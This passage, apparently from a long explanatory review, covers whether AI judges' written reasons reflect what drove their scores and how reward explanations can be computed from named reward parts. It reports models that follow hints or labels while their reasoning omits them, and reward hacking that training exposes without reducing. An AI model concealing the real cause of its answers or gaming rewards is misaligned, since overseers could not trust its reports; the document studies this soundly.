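Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward models for following hints to wrong answers. The models came to rely on the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This result matches the sceptics' argument most closely, because the reward depended only on the answer and the written reasoning didn't change to match the models' behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares such reasoning to the work of a defence attorney, who builds a case for a conclusion already reached by other means.

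Young repeated the hint test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. The rate was 79.4% for hints presented as unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% for hints attributed to a professor and 35.5% for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer.

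These higher figures don't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8% in Young's and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. Scores also depend heavily on the grader. For Qwen3.5-27B, one automated method found acknowledgements in 98.9% of cases and another in 68.3%.

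Young also compared the long working-out that reasoning models write with the separate answer they then give the user. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the workings mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though an answer that only states a letter would also count as omitting the hint. Either way, if a judge reasons first and then writes the two-sentence justification that its prompt asks for, the justification may omit a cause that the working-out mentions.

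The hint tests are limited as evidence about judges because they involve models explaining their own answers to exam questions, and because the causes they use are easy to state in words. A judge swayed by the length of a preamble may not represent that influence in any form it could report. Only experiments on judges' own reasons can show how far these results apply to judges.

### Training models to mention the cause

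If ordinary training doesn't favour admissions, developers could add a stage that does. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tries this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, using a method called *verbalization fine-tuning*.

They first gave Llama questions with and without a hint and picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. For these cases, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning Llama had written without the hint, changing as little as possible so that it gave the hinted answer and named the hint as the reason. They then trained Llama to imitate the edited texts, which covered two types of hint. Afterwards, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for following seven types, including five that it had not seen in the first stage.

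The main measure was the share of all responses that were undetected hacks:

$$\text{undetected} = (1 - \text{verbalization rate}) \times \text{cue influence rate}.$$

The cue influence rate is how often the hint determines the answer, and the verbalization rate is how often the reasoning then names the hint as a reason. On the five new types of hint, the model with the extra training named the hint 94% of the time, leaving 6% of its responses as undetected hacks. Without the extra training, 88% were undetected hacks. The rate was 99% for a third model, which had first learned to ignore hints, because reinforcement learning taught it to use them anyway and it almost never mentioned them. All three final models followed the hints nearly every time, so the extra training exposed the hacking but did not reduce it. Siegel and Turpin, in a plain-language account for Scale AI, describe how the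 reasoning would otherwise argue that answer A is correct without mentioning that a professor's supposed opinion had determined the choice.

An admission is useful only if the model doesn't make it when the hint has no effect. Before reinforcement learning, the model avoided false admissions 97% of the time on new types of hint. By the end of training, it named the hint almost every time. That was correct in an environment where hints always determined the answer, but it makes an admission much less informative. The admissions also became vaguer. Early ones often gave both the answer the evidence supported and the hinted one, while later ones mostly noted only that there was a hint.

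This is a counterexample to the claim that training can't favour the true cause. It worked because Turpin and colleagues had planted the cause themselves and so could write it into the training texts. One could train a judge in the same way to report that length or an authoritative tone had swayed it. It is an open question whether the judge would then report influences that nobody had thought to plant. Turpin and colleagues tested only new hints that were fairly similar to the old ones, and their graders knew which hint to look for.

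Mendi and Bent tried to avoid the need to know the cause by rewarding dependence on the reasoning itself:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\text{dep}).$$

Here $\text{dep}$ is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0 for a wrong decision, 1 for a correct decision with $\text{dep} = 0$, and 1.3 for a correct decision with $\text{dep} = 1$.

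The bonus did not measurably improve faithfulness or the decisions. Mendi and Bent explain this using the filler experiment. Cutting the reasoning short makes the model more likely to speak, whatever the removed sentences contained. A model can therefore earn the bonus by depending on whether the reasoning is there, without depending on its content. A reward that compared real reasoning with filler would close this loophole.

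The diagnosis identifies a real flaw in the reward, but it may not fully explain the result. If the model had learned to exploit the loophole, the dependence that the bonus measured should have risen, but it didn't. GRPO may also have had too little signal to learn from, because in about 15 of every 16 groups in the original set-up, all the rollouts received the same reward. A run with far more usable groups didn't improve the decisions either, though Mendi and Bent report no effect on faithfulness from that run.

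After training with the bonus, the explanations' stated reason for speaking, such as a factual error that needed correcting, matched the type of problem built into the conversation 47.4% of the time, up from 37.8% before training. A reader would have found the explanations more accurate, though the tests of faithfulness showed little change.

### Credit without text

In Mendi and Bent's experiments, the model that reasoned before deciding also performed worse. It scored 0.54 on a measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight, while the best Qwen model of this size, which decided immediately without writing anything, scored 0.62. If written reasons are unreliable and lower performance, a developer might leave them out.

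Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, do this for step credit. They use Jev 1.13, a commercial *decision model*, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and writes no text. After each rollout it receives the task, a log of actions and results, and the outcome. For every step it answers whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The probability $p$ becomes a credit, which the program adds to the usual advantage:

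$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}, \qquad A = A^{\text{RL}} + w\,c.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the group of rollouts, and $w$ sets the weight of the credit. Because the credit doesn't depend on differences in outcome, it can separate good steps from bad ones even when every rollout fails. At the start of training, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop.

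Fan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding the decision model's credit to GRPO raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms it had seen in training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring a whole ALFWorld training run cost less than $20. They also tested a simple rule that credited any valid new action that had an effect. After 60 iterations, in one run per method, the agent trained with this rule succeeded 11.4% of the time in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with the decision model. The agent trained with the rule had learned to keep looking around and checking its inventory.

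The scores still needed correction before they could guide training. On WebShop an untrained agent usually buys the wrong thing, so purchases averaged only 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Suppose one purchase scores 0.14 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. Measured against the average for all steps, its credit is $(0.14 - 0.20)/0.2 = -0.3$, which teaches the agent to buy less. Measured against the average for purchases, its credit is $+0.3$, and Fan and colleagues adopted this comparison for WebShop. They could identify the problem before the first update by checking the average score for each type of action, without any written reasons.

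An inspector loses the explanation of individual cases. A low score for a purchase doesn't show whether the product, the colour or the price lowered it, or whether the decision model misread the page. A reader can at least look for that kind of mistake in a written assessment, such as the one in which Ma and colleagues' model mistook a Henley for a dress shirt. Jev is also closed, so Fan and colleagues can't examine its internal state as Mendi and Bent did with Qwen, and they don't know what data its developers trained it on. An inspector could still change a line of the log and see whether the score changes.

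The experiments don't establish that written reasons add nothing, because Fan and colleagues never trained an agent with a judge that writes them. They compared the decision model with such a judge only on tests of finding errors, where the judge cost tens to hundreds of times more. Removing the text also doesn't solve the problem of faithfulness. A developer who sees a high score will naturally take it to mean that the step made progress, because that was the question, but the probability may depend on something else. When Fan and colleagues reworded the question, success in new rooms after 60 iterations fell from 82.9% to 77.1%, again in one run each.

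## The case for computing the explanation from the reward itself

A written reason may omit what produced a score, and a bare probability gives no reason at all. A developer can instead build the reward from named parts and use their values as the explanation. Words only label the parts. Nobody has to trust a model's account of its own scoring, because the explanation consists of the same numbers that are added up to compute the reward in training.

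Researchers proposed computing explanations from the reward itself before language models became common judges. Some early methods learned from human-written explanations to generate similar sentences about an agent's actions. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such sentences can be plausible without being valid, and that people who trust an agent because of them do so without good reason. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, find *reward decomposition* appealing because it avoids some of the concerns about other kinds of explanation.

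### Splitting a value into named parts

In reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, the designer writes the reward as a sum of meaningful types before training starts. The agent's values then split in the same way:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a).$$

Here $C$ is the set of types, such as safety and speed. $R_c$ is the reward of type $c$ for the current step, and $Q_c$ is how much reward of that type the agent expects from now on. To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, a program subtracts the values type by type:

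$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b).$$

The resulting list is a *reward difference explanation*. Suppose a self-driving car chooses a motorway over a shorter mountain road, and the differences are +8 for safety, +3 for speed, +1 for comfort, −5 for fuel and −2 for wear. The advantages add up to 12 and the disadvantages to 7, so the motorway scores 5 points higher.

Five numbers are easy to read, but fifty wouldn't be. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together:

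$$\arg\min_{E \subseteq P} |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in E} \Delta_c > \sum_{c \in N} |\Delta_c|,$$

where $P$ contains the types that favour the chosen action and $N$ the rest. Safety alone is enough for the motorway, because 8 is more than 7. If safety were worth only +6, the explanation would need speed as well. Several sets can be equally small, so Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, add the advantages from largest to smallest until they outweigh the disadvantages.

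A sufficient reason may not be necessary. Without its safety advantage, the motorway would lose by 3 points, so here safety is both sufficient and necessary. But if speed were also worth +8, either advantage alone would outweigh the disadvantages. A minimal explanation would name only one advantage, and removing it would not change the car's choice.

The full list is faithful to the learned values because the car picks the action with the higher total, and the differences add up to the gap between the totals. It also supports predictions that anyone can check. For example, if the fuel difference changed from −5 to −11, the car would take the mountain road.

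The list can still be wrong about the world. The +8 for safety is the car's own estimate of what will happen if it keeps driving as it does now. If the car never encountered ice in training and the motorway is icy tonight, that estimate can be wrong and the choice dangerous, even though the list correctly explains why the car made it. The labels can also mislead, since the arithmetic is just as exact if a designer gives the name "safety" to a term that only counts hard braking.

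Lin and colleagues add that meaningful predictions explain a preference only if the agent uses them to form it. A separate program might accurately predict a car's fuel use even if the car's decisions don't depend on fuel. They therefore make the agent predict named features of its future, such as the fuel it will use, and compute its values from those predictions alone. A small network combines the predictions, so the value needn't be a plain sum of them.

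They call an explanation *sound* if its weighted parts add up to the whole difference in value:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b) = \sum_i W_i \, \Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference in predicted feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its weight. For values that aren't plain sums, they find the weights with *integrated gradients*, a method that averages each feature's effect along a straight line between the two predictions. Suppose a courier values a job at the chance of delivery times the fee. One job offers a 0.9 chance of 8 euros, worth 7.2, and another a 0.5 chance of 10 euros, worth 5. Along the line between them the fee averages 9 euros and the chance averages 0.7. The better chance therefore contributes $9 \times 0.4 = 3.6$, the lower fee contributes $0.7 \times (-2) = -1.4$, and the two add up to the difference of 2.2.

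Soundness doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Changing the chance first and the fee second would give contributions of +4.0 and −1.8, which also add up to 2.2. When features interact, the total doesn't determine how much each one contributed, so part of the explanation comes from the method. With a plain sum, every order gives the same contributions.

These explanations concern an agent's preference for an action, but the same subtraction can explain why training reinforced it. The value of a state is an average of Q-values, so it also splits by type, and the advantage becomes

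$$A(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} \left( Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s) \right).$$

A developer could then see how much each type of reward pushed an action's probability up or down. Dividing every advantage by the same standard deviation only rescales each type's contribution, but clipping acts on the total, and there is no natural way to divide its effect among the types.

Milani and colleagues think charts of these components may help lay people understand an agent's objectives, but that developers need more to act on them. A chart might show that the car overestimates the motorway's safety, but not which experiences led to that estimate. They suggest combining the charts with methods that trace each estimate back to the training data.

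### Credit for each criterion

Developers who train language models on open-ended questions often use a *rubric*, a list of separate written criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. The reward therefore already has named parts, but ordinary training discards them by giving every token an advantage computed only from the total.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep the parts. Let $s_j$ be the points for criterion $j$ and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ meets it and 0 if not. They subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage of an answer splits exactly into one signed credit per criterion:

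$$A_{ij} = \frac{s_j}{S}\,(z_{ij} - \bar{z}_j), \qquad A_i = A_{i1} + A_{i2} + \dots$$

Here $\bar{z}_j$ is the share of the group's answers that meet criterion $j$, and $S$ is the number of points available. Suppose the question is how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives five points for naming the signs that call for a doctor and five for the right dose of medicine, and half the answers in the group meet each criterion. An answer that names the signs but gets the dose wrong has credits of +0.25 and −0.25. Its advantage is 0, so the answer contributes nothing to ordinary training, although it has one part to encourage and one to discourage.

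The next step spreads each credit over the answer's tokens. The program runs the model over the finished answer twice, once with the criterion added to the prompt and once without, and measures how far the criterion changes the probabilities of the next token. Tokens where it changes them more receive more of the credit:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \omega_{ij,t}.$$

The weights $\omega_{ij,t}$ are positive and average 1 over the answer, so each credit keeps its sign and its average size. In the fever example, suppose a token in the sentence about the dose has a weight of 3 for the dose criterion and 0.5 for the other. Its advantage is $-0.25 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = -0.625$. A token in the sentence about warning signs, with the two weights swapped, gets +0.625. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues compute token weights only for the two criteria with the largest credits in each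 answer and spread the other credits evenly over the tokens.

Cancellation like this is common. Zhu and colleagues found that at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the answer's overall advantage in up to 54.6% of rollouts in medicine and 50.4% in science. A developer who inferred each criterion's sign from the overall advantage would be wrong about at least one criterion in those rollouts.

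They trained versions of Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific questions, with a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge. The average score on seven benchmarks was 55.3% before training, 60.3% after ordinary rubric training and 64.5% after CoCA. In medicine, CoCA's model met 46.3% of the criteria that the untrained model had missed, compared with 36.7% under ordinary training. It failed 8.6% of the criteria that the untrained model had met, compared with 10.8% under ordinary training.

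When Zhu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, the average fell to 53.1%, worse than with no training at all. So it matters which tokens get the credit. It also matters how relevance is measured. CoCA uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Replacing it with the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric, lowered the average to 59.2%, below the result of spreading every credit evenly.

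In CoCA's explanation, the credits for the criteria therefore add up exactly to the advantage by construction, but the map from criteria to tokens is only a useful estimate. It shows where each criterion changes the model's predictions, and no one tested it by removing those tokens and having the judge grade the answer again.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a method related to hindsight distillation. Without using the judge's marks, they trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that could read the rubric. The average fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. Imitating the copy needn't earn more reward, even if the copy writes better answers, because its preferences between tokens don't depend on which criteria the answer met. The researchers found that the copy's signal opposed the one derived from the marks for nearly half of the criterion-token pairs. This supports using text to decide where credit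 goes and the measured outcome to set its sign and size.

### Credit along a verifier's own checks

CoCA still needs a judge to mark the criteria. On tasks where a program, the *verifier*, decides whether an agent has succeeded, the parts of the reward can be lines of code. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier's internal checks to assign credit. In its example from ALFWorld, the household simulation, the agent must heat an egg and put it on the countertop. The verifier checks whether the object is an egg, whether it is hot and where it ends up, but an ordinary training algorithm receives only the final verdict.

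VICT, short for verifier-instrumented credit tracing, turns each check into an *atom*, a small executable test. At any point in a rollout, an atom is satisfied, unsatisfied, unknown or violated. An evidence map links each atom to the facts it depends on, such as the egg's temperature in the simulator's log. Atoms can also depend on each other. In a customer-service task, for example, a booking change may be allowed only after the customer has confirmed it. An atom can have a written description, but only the code determines its status.

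Before using the atoms, VICT checks that together they reproduce the original verifier. It computes the largest error over a set of test rollouts,

$$\epsilon = \max_{\tau} \left| F(\bar{\mathbf{z}}(\tau)) - V(\tau) \right|,$$

where $V$ is the verifier's score, $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ the final status of the atoms and $F$ the rule that combines them. For a verifier with exact answers the error must be zero. The test set includes deliberately altered rollouts, for instance one without the heating step, to see whether the atoms and the verifier change their verdicts together. VICT doesn't use atoms that fail.

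VICT then links actions to atoms with *proof edges*. A program draws an edge only if the log shows that an action changed a fact the atom depends on, revealed evidence for the atom, finalised it (by buying a product, say) or violated it. If the log shows no such link, VICT leaves the atom without an edge.

An edge shows where credit may go, but not how much. For that, VICT looks for a compact group of atoms that mattered to the verdict. In a rollout that did better than its group, these are atoms whose removal would lower the score. In a worse one, they are atoms whose repair would raise it. The program edits the atoms' statuses and recomputes the score, without running the agent again. The result is a correction to the usual advantage,

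$$A^{\text{final}}_{i,t} = A^{\text{base}}_i + \lambda\, \text{clip}\!\left(A^{\text{VICT}}_{i,t}, -c, c\right),$$

where $\lambda$ scales the correction and $c$ limits its size.

Suppose a failed rollout finds the egg but puts it in the wrong place, and its base advantage is −0.58. Taking the egg might receive a correction of +0.3, for a total of −0.28, and the wrong placement a correction of −0.3, which brings it to −0.88. Opening the fridge changes no atom that mattered, so it stays at −0.58. For each correction, VICT logs the action, the atom, the evidence and the size, so a developer can look up why the placement lost 0.3 without asking a model to explain.

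With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, VICT reached 93.7% success on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. When Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of credited actions the same but assigned the proof edges at random, success was only 79.4% and 67.3%, so the gain doesn't come merely from concentrating credit on a few actions. Simply rewarding the agent for each satisfied atom reached 88.6% and 78.2%, about two-thirds of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from using the verifier's checks at all, and the tracing adds the rest.

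The atoms reproduced the verifier's score in at least 99.7% of ordinary test rollouts and 98.6% of altered ones, across household tasks, shopping and two kinds of customer service. Proof edges covered between 84.9% and 92.4% of the atoms that mattered. Every correction VICT made had a proof edge, as its rule requires. As its designers acknowledge, this only shows that the code does what they intended, and it doesn't measure how often the credit was right.

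The log also can't explain why most individual actions deserved their advantage. By the end of training, only 18.6% of actions on ALFWorld and 15.3% on WebShop received a correction, and every other action still got the same advantage as the whole rollout.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also caution that a proof edge makes an action eligible for credit under the verifier's rules, but doesn't show that the action was causally necessary. Suppose a shopping agent opens a page that reveals a shirt's price, and the next page it was going to open anyway shows the same price. Opening the first page gets the credit for revealing the evidence, although the purchase would have gone just as well without it. A programmer can also link an atom to the wrong fact in the log, and the error may go unnoticed because the atoms can still produce the right verdict.

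The bridge search shows how the verifier limits the explanation. The verifier checks only whether the final year is correct, so the only atom would be "the year is correct" and the only proof edge would lead to step 10, where the agent gives its answer. The decisive mistake was opening the father's biography at step 3, but the verifier doesn't check whose biography the agent read. A programmer couldn't add an atom for this, because VICT may expose only facts that the verifier already uses or that are needed to reproduce its score.

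### When the reward has no visible parts

Reward decomposition, CoCA and VICT all need the parts to exist before training, but many developers have a finished judge or reward model that outputs a label or a number. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, distinguishes *intrinsic* explanations, which come from a design people can interpret, from *post-hoc* ones, which researchers generate after training. Developers with an opaque reward can use only post-hoc explanations.

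*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) explains LLM judges that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Its method, CLoVE, checks written rationalisations against the judge's behaviour. A separate language model proposes reasons for each possible label. A program called LIME estimates which words in the prompt pushed the judge towards each label by removing words and seeing how the verdict changes. Another language model then discards any reason that those words don't support.

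One judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. According to LIME, "cut off" pushed the label towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" pushed it towards "harmless". The finished explanation is that the prompt is harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry. From the DESPITE clause, a developer can see that the judge needs an exception for cooking.

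Gajcin and colleagues describe the surviving reasons as causally sufficient to flip the verdict, but the method doesn't test this, because LIME tests words rather than reasons. Only a language model's output supports summarizing "cut off" as "distressing imagery", and the judge's verdict may depend on the words "cut off" in any context, with or without imagery.

A companion method, GloVE, merges many such explanations into general rules that describe a judge's decisions. Gajcin and colleagues measured how often the rules gave the same label as the judge. Across seven datasets, agreement ranged from 71% to 98% for the judge Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard. Some of the high figures are weak evidence that the rules match the judge's behavior. On SimpleSafetyTests, a collection of dangerous requests, agreement was 95% and 97%, but a rule that called everything harmful would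 also do well there. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous prompts with innocent ones that sound alarming, agreement was 74% and 60%.

In another experiment, Gajcin and colleagues pasted unrelated text around the prompts in one dataset. The accuracy of the judge, Granite Guardian, fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the GloVE rules rose by 4 points. They count this as robustness, which it would be if the rules were meant to replace the judge. But the rules failed as a description of the judge, because they didn't capture how irrelevant text reduces its accuracy. A developer who used the judge's verdicts as a reward would want to know about this weakness.

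*Explaining Learned Reward Functions With Counterfactual Trajectories* takes a related approach, explaining a learned reward by contrasting whole rollouts with altered versions of them. To test whether the contrasts are informative, the researchers trained a second model on them as a stand-in for a person. Its predictions moved closer to the real reward function on rollouts it hadn't seen, and it learned to judge differences in reward between rollouts accurately. This is a good test because it measures what a reader could learn about the reward rather than how convincing the explanation sounds, although a model may learn from examples that would baffle a person. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations remain under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

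An opaque reward can also be explained by the data behind it. Many reward models learn from comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, ask which of these comparisons account for the high reward of a bad response. The last layer of such a model usually computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\phi$ the list of features. They look for a small set of comparisons whose feature differences, suitably averaged, match the features of the bad response:

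$$\phi(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \sum_i \omega_i \left[\phi(x_i, y_i^{w}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{l})\right].$$

Here $y_i^w$ is the response people preferred in comparison $i$, $y_i^l$ is the one they rejected, and the weights $\omega_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. Because the reward is linear in the features, the bad response's reward is the same weighted average of the reward gaps between preferred and rejected responses. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gaps of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the bad response has a reward of 1.55, and the first comparison accounts for 1.0 of it.

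Many sets of comparisons can produce a match, so Liu and colleagues choose the set whose members are closest to the bad response. If no average matches exactly, they explain the nearest point that an average can reach. The numbers then add up to that point's reward, which may differ from the real reward.

The equation holds whether or not the comparisons caused the high reward. Even a comparison that the reward model never saw in training could appear in it, provided it had the right features. Testing for causation means training a reward model without those comparisons and checking whether it still gives the bad response a high reward.

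Liu and colleagues use a method that takes less computation. They make the reward model unlearn the comparisons by training it to assign low probability to the recorded preferences, and then adjust the language model to the new reward. They report that this improves alignment, but the improvement is weak evidence about the cause. The reward of the bad response is an average of the gaps, so with the features fixed, shrinking all the gaps lowers that reward even if these comparisons did not contribute to it originally.

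### Where the parts run out

All of this works best when the goal has natural parts, and many goals don't. A driver can separate safety from fuel, but it is much harder to list what makes a condolence letter tactful. Lin and colleagues defend hand-made features by arguing that in many applications they already exist or experts can supply them with reasonable effort, and that the alternative is often a heat map over raw input that each viewer interprets differently. VICT provides some evidence that the effort is reasonable. Its adapters took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours to write, although these were for tasks that already had a checking program.

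A decomposition can also add up correctly without being informative. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent could learn perfectly well from a single feature equal to the whole reward, but that this would explain nothing. That feature would still satisfy the equations. A rubric for the condolence letter could have the same problem if most of the points were for "overall tact".

A different problem with finer criteria is that qualities interact. A condolence letter might mention the person who died, offer help and avoid clichés, earning every point, and still read as cold. A sum of the points can't represent this, and with a more flexible combination, the total can be divided among the criteria in several ways, as in the courier example. A model can also learn to earn the points without writing a better letter.

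A judged criterion also needs its own explanation. CoCA can show that the fever answer lost 0.25 because the judge marked the dose criterion as unmet, but not why the judge did so. If the judge writes a reason, that reason is open to the same doubts as any other written reason. Suppose the judge marks the warning signs as present whenever an answer contains a bulleted list. CoCA would still place most of the credit on the sentence about warning signs, because it finds the relevant tokens from the model's reaction to the criterion, not the judge's. The display would look reasonable even though the answer earned the points for its bullets.

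Breaking up the reward still makes this mistake easier to find. If the whole answer gets a single score, a developer who suspects the bullets influenced it has to work out which of many qualities they affected. A separate mark for warning signs lets the developer remove the bullets, keep the wording and see whether that mark changes. A program could also check some criteria without a judge, for example by comparing the dose with a table, which leaves the judge with fewer and narrower questions.

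Li, Zhang and colleagues limit VICT to verifiers whose checks a program can run or whose evidence appears in the log. They write that extending it to language-model judges would require atoms grounded in evidence that people can audit, and that criteria produced by a prompt alone wouldn't be enough. But developers often use a judge because they have no program that can check the answer. For those tasks, a computed explanation can show exactly how the judge's marks became a reward, but someone still has to find out what produced the marks.

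## Does the written reason determine the score?

Suppose a judge gives step 3 of the bridge search 2 out of 10 and writes that the model opened the wrong man's biography. An experimenter has three ways to test whether this reason determined the score. The first is to change something irrelevant, such as the length of the step's preamble, and see whether the score changes while the reason stays the same. The second is to rewrite the reason to say that the biography was the right one, then have the judge continue from there and give a score. The third is to show someone the reason without the score and ask them to guess the score.

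Changing a cue in the judge's input can reveal a cause that the written reason leaves out, but only one the experimenter thought to test. Editing the reason and checking whether the score changes tests the link between them directly, provided the judge writes its reason before its score. Guessing the score from the reason shows whether the two are consistent, but a reason made up afterwards to suit the score would also fit it very well. Most published experiments on judges change a cue. Other researchers compare judges' reasons with the ones people give, which doesn't test whether the reason determines the score.

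### Swapping the label on an answer

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six language-model judges pairs of answers, with an invented label after each answer. The label might say that an expert wrote the answer, that it dated from 1950 or 2025, or that its author was young, female or uneducated. They then swapped the two labels without changing the answers. They used 100 pairs of explanatory answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing. For each judge, they measured how far the swap shifted the verdicts and how often the written reason mentioned the label.

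On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date than when it had the older one, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B mentioned the dates in 57% and 46% of their reasons on the factual questions, and their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points. On creative writing, they mentioned the dates in only 5% and 0% of their reasons, although the shifts were nearly as large.

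The 57% covers all of Qwen's reasons, including those for verdicts that the swap didn't change, so we can't conclude that Qwen acknowledged 57% of the changes. A rate of zero is easier to interpret, because it must also hold for the changed verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with much the same design, also found that labels shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemini, and that the justifications never mentioned the labels.

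Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt has the judge give its verdict before its reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasons determine verdicts, but it does show that a reason can omit something that strongly affected the verdict. The six judges are also fairly old models, and Young's hint tests suggest that rates of acknowledgement vary widely between models.

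Marioriyad and colleagues count a judge as faithful if it either ignores the labels or writes that it followed them. A judge that wrote "I prefer the first answer because an expert wrote it" could therefore be biased and still count as faithful.

### A thousand summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, set a stricter standard, which they call *cue invariance*. Let $X$ be the texts the judge compares, $C$ the irrelevant cues, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

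$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X],$$

where $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it praises detail. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. The second half of that is clearly right, since a judge that always declared a tie and always wrote the same sentence would pass. As a condition for faithfulness, though, it isn't necessary either, because the judge that admits to following the expert label fails it.

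They built a new collection of 1,000 summaries of documents on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology, so that the judges wouldn't have seen the texts in training. In most of the experiments a single language model wrote both summaries in a pair, as two paraphrases of the same content. Two people who looked at 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then compared the pairs under five conditions:

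- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: summary 1 carries the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label "TradML", for an older machine-learning method.
- *Flip*: the same labels the other way round.
- *Placebo*: badges that sound credible but carry no information about quality.
- *Reveal-After*: the judge decides under Flip, then sees the Truth labels and may revise.

The plain judge gives a verdict and then an explanation of two to four sentences. It could have answered "Tie" but never did. The table shows how many times in 1,000 it preferred summary 1.

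| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels the judges split roughly evenly, as they should with near-equal texts. With the Truth labels three of them chose summary 1 every time. To express this, Tapwal and colleagues divide the movement towards the side the label favours by all the movement there was:

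$$\text{LAO} = \frac{\text{towards the label}}{\text{towards the label} + \text{away from it} + \text{into ties}}.$$

Label-anchoring in outcomes (LAO) is the fraction of changed verdicts that moved towards the label. Under Truth, 46% of Gemma's verdicts moved towards the label and none moved elsewhere, so its LAO is 1. All five plain judges score 1 under Truth. LAO can be high even when very few verdicts moved. In one of the other set-ups, Qwen scored about 0.77 because 10 verdicts in 1,000 moved towards the label and 3 moved away from it.

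The Flip column is harder to explain. With the labels swapped, all five judges still chose summary 1 far more often than under Blind, and Mistral and Zephyr chose it every time. LAO for the plain judges under Flip is accordingly about zero. If the judges preferred whichever summary was labeled "LLM", they should have switched to summary 2. An appendix to the paper nevertheless describes the same counts as strong anchoring to misleading labels. The counts support the conclusion that the presence of labels changed the verdicts drastically, but not that the judges preferred the "LLM" label.

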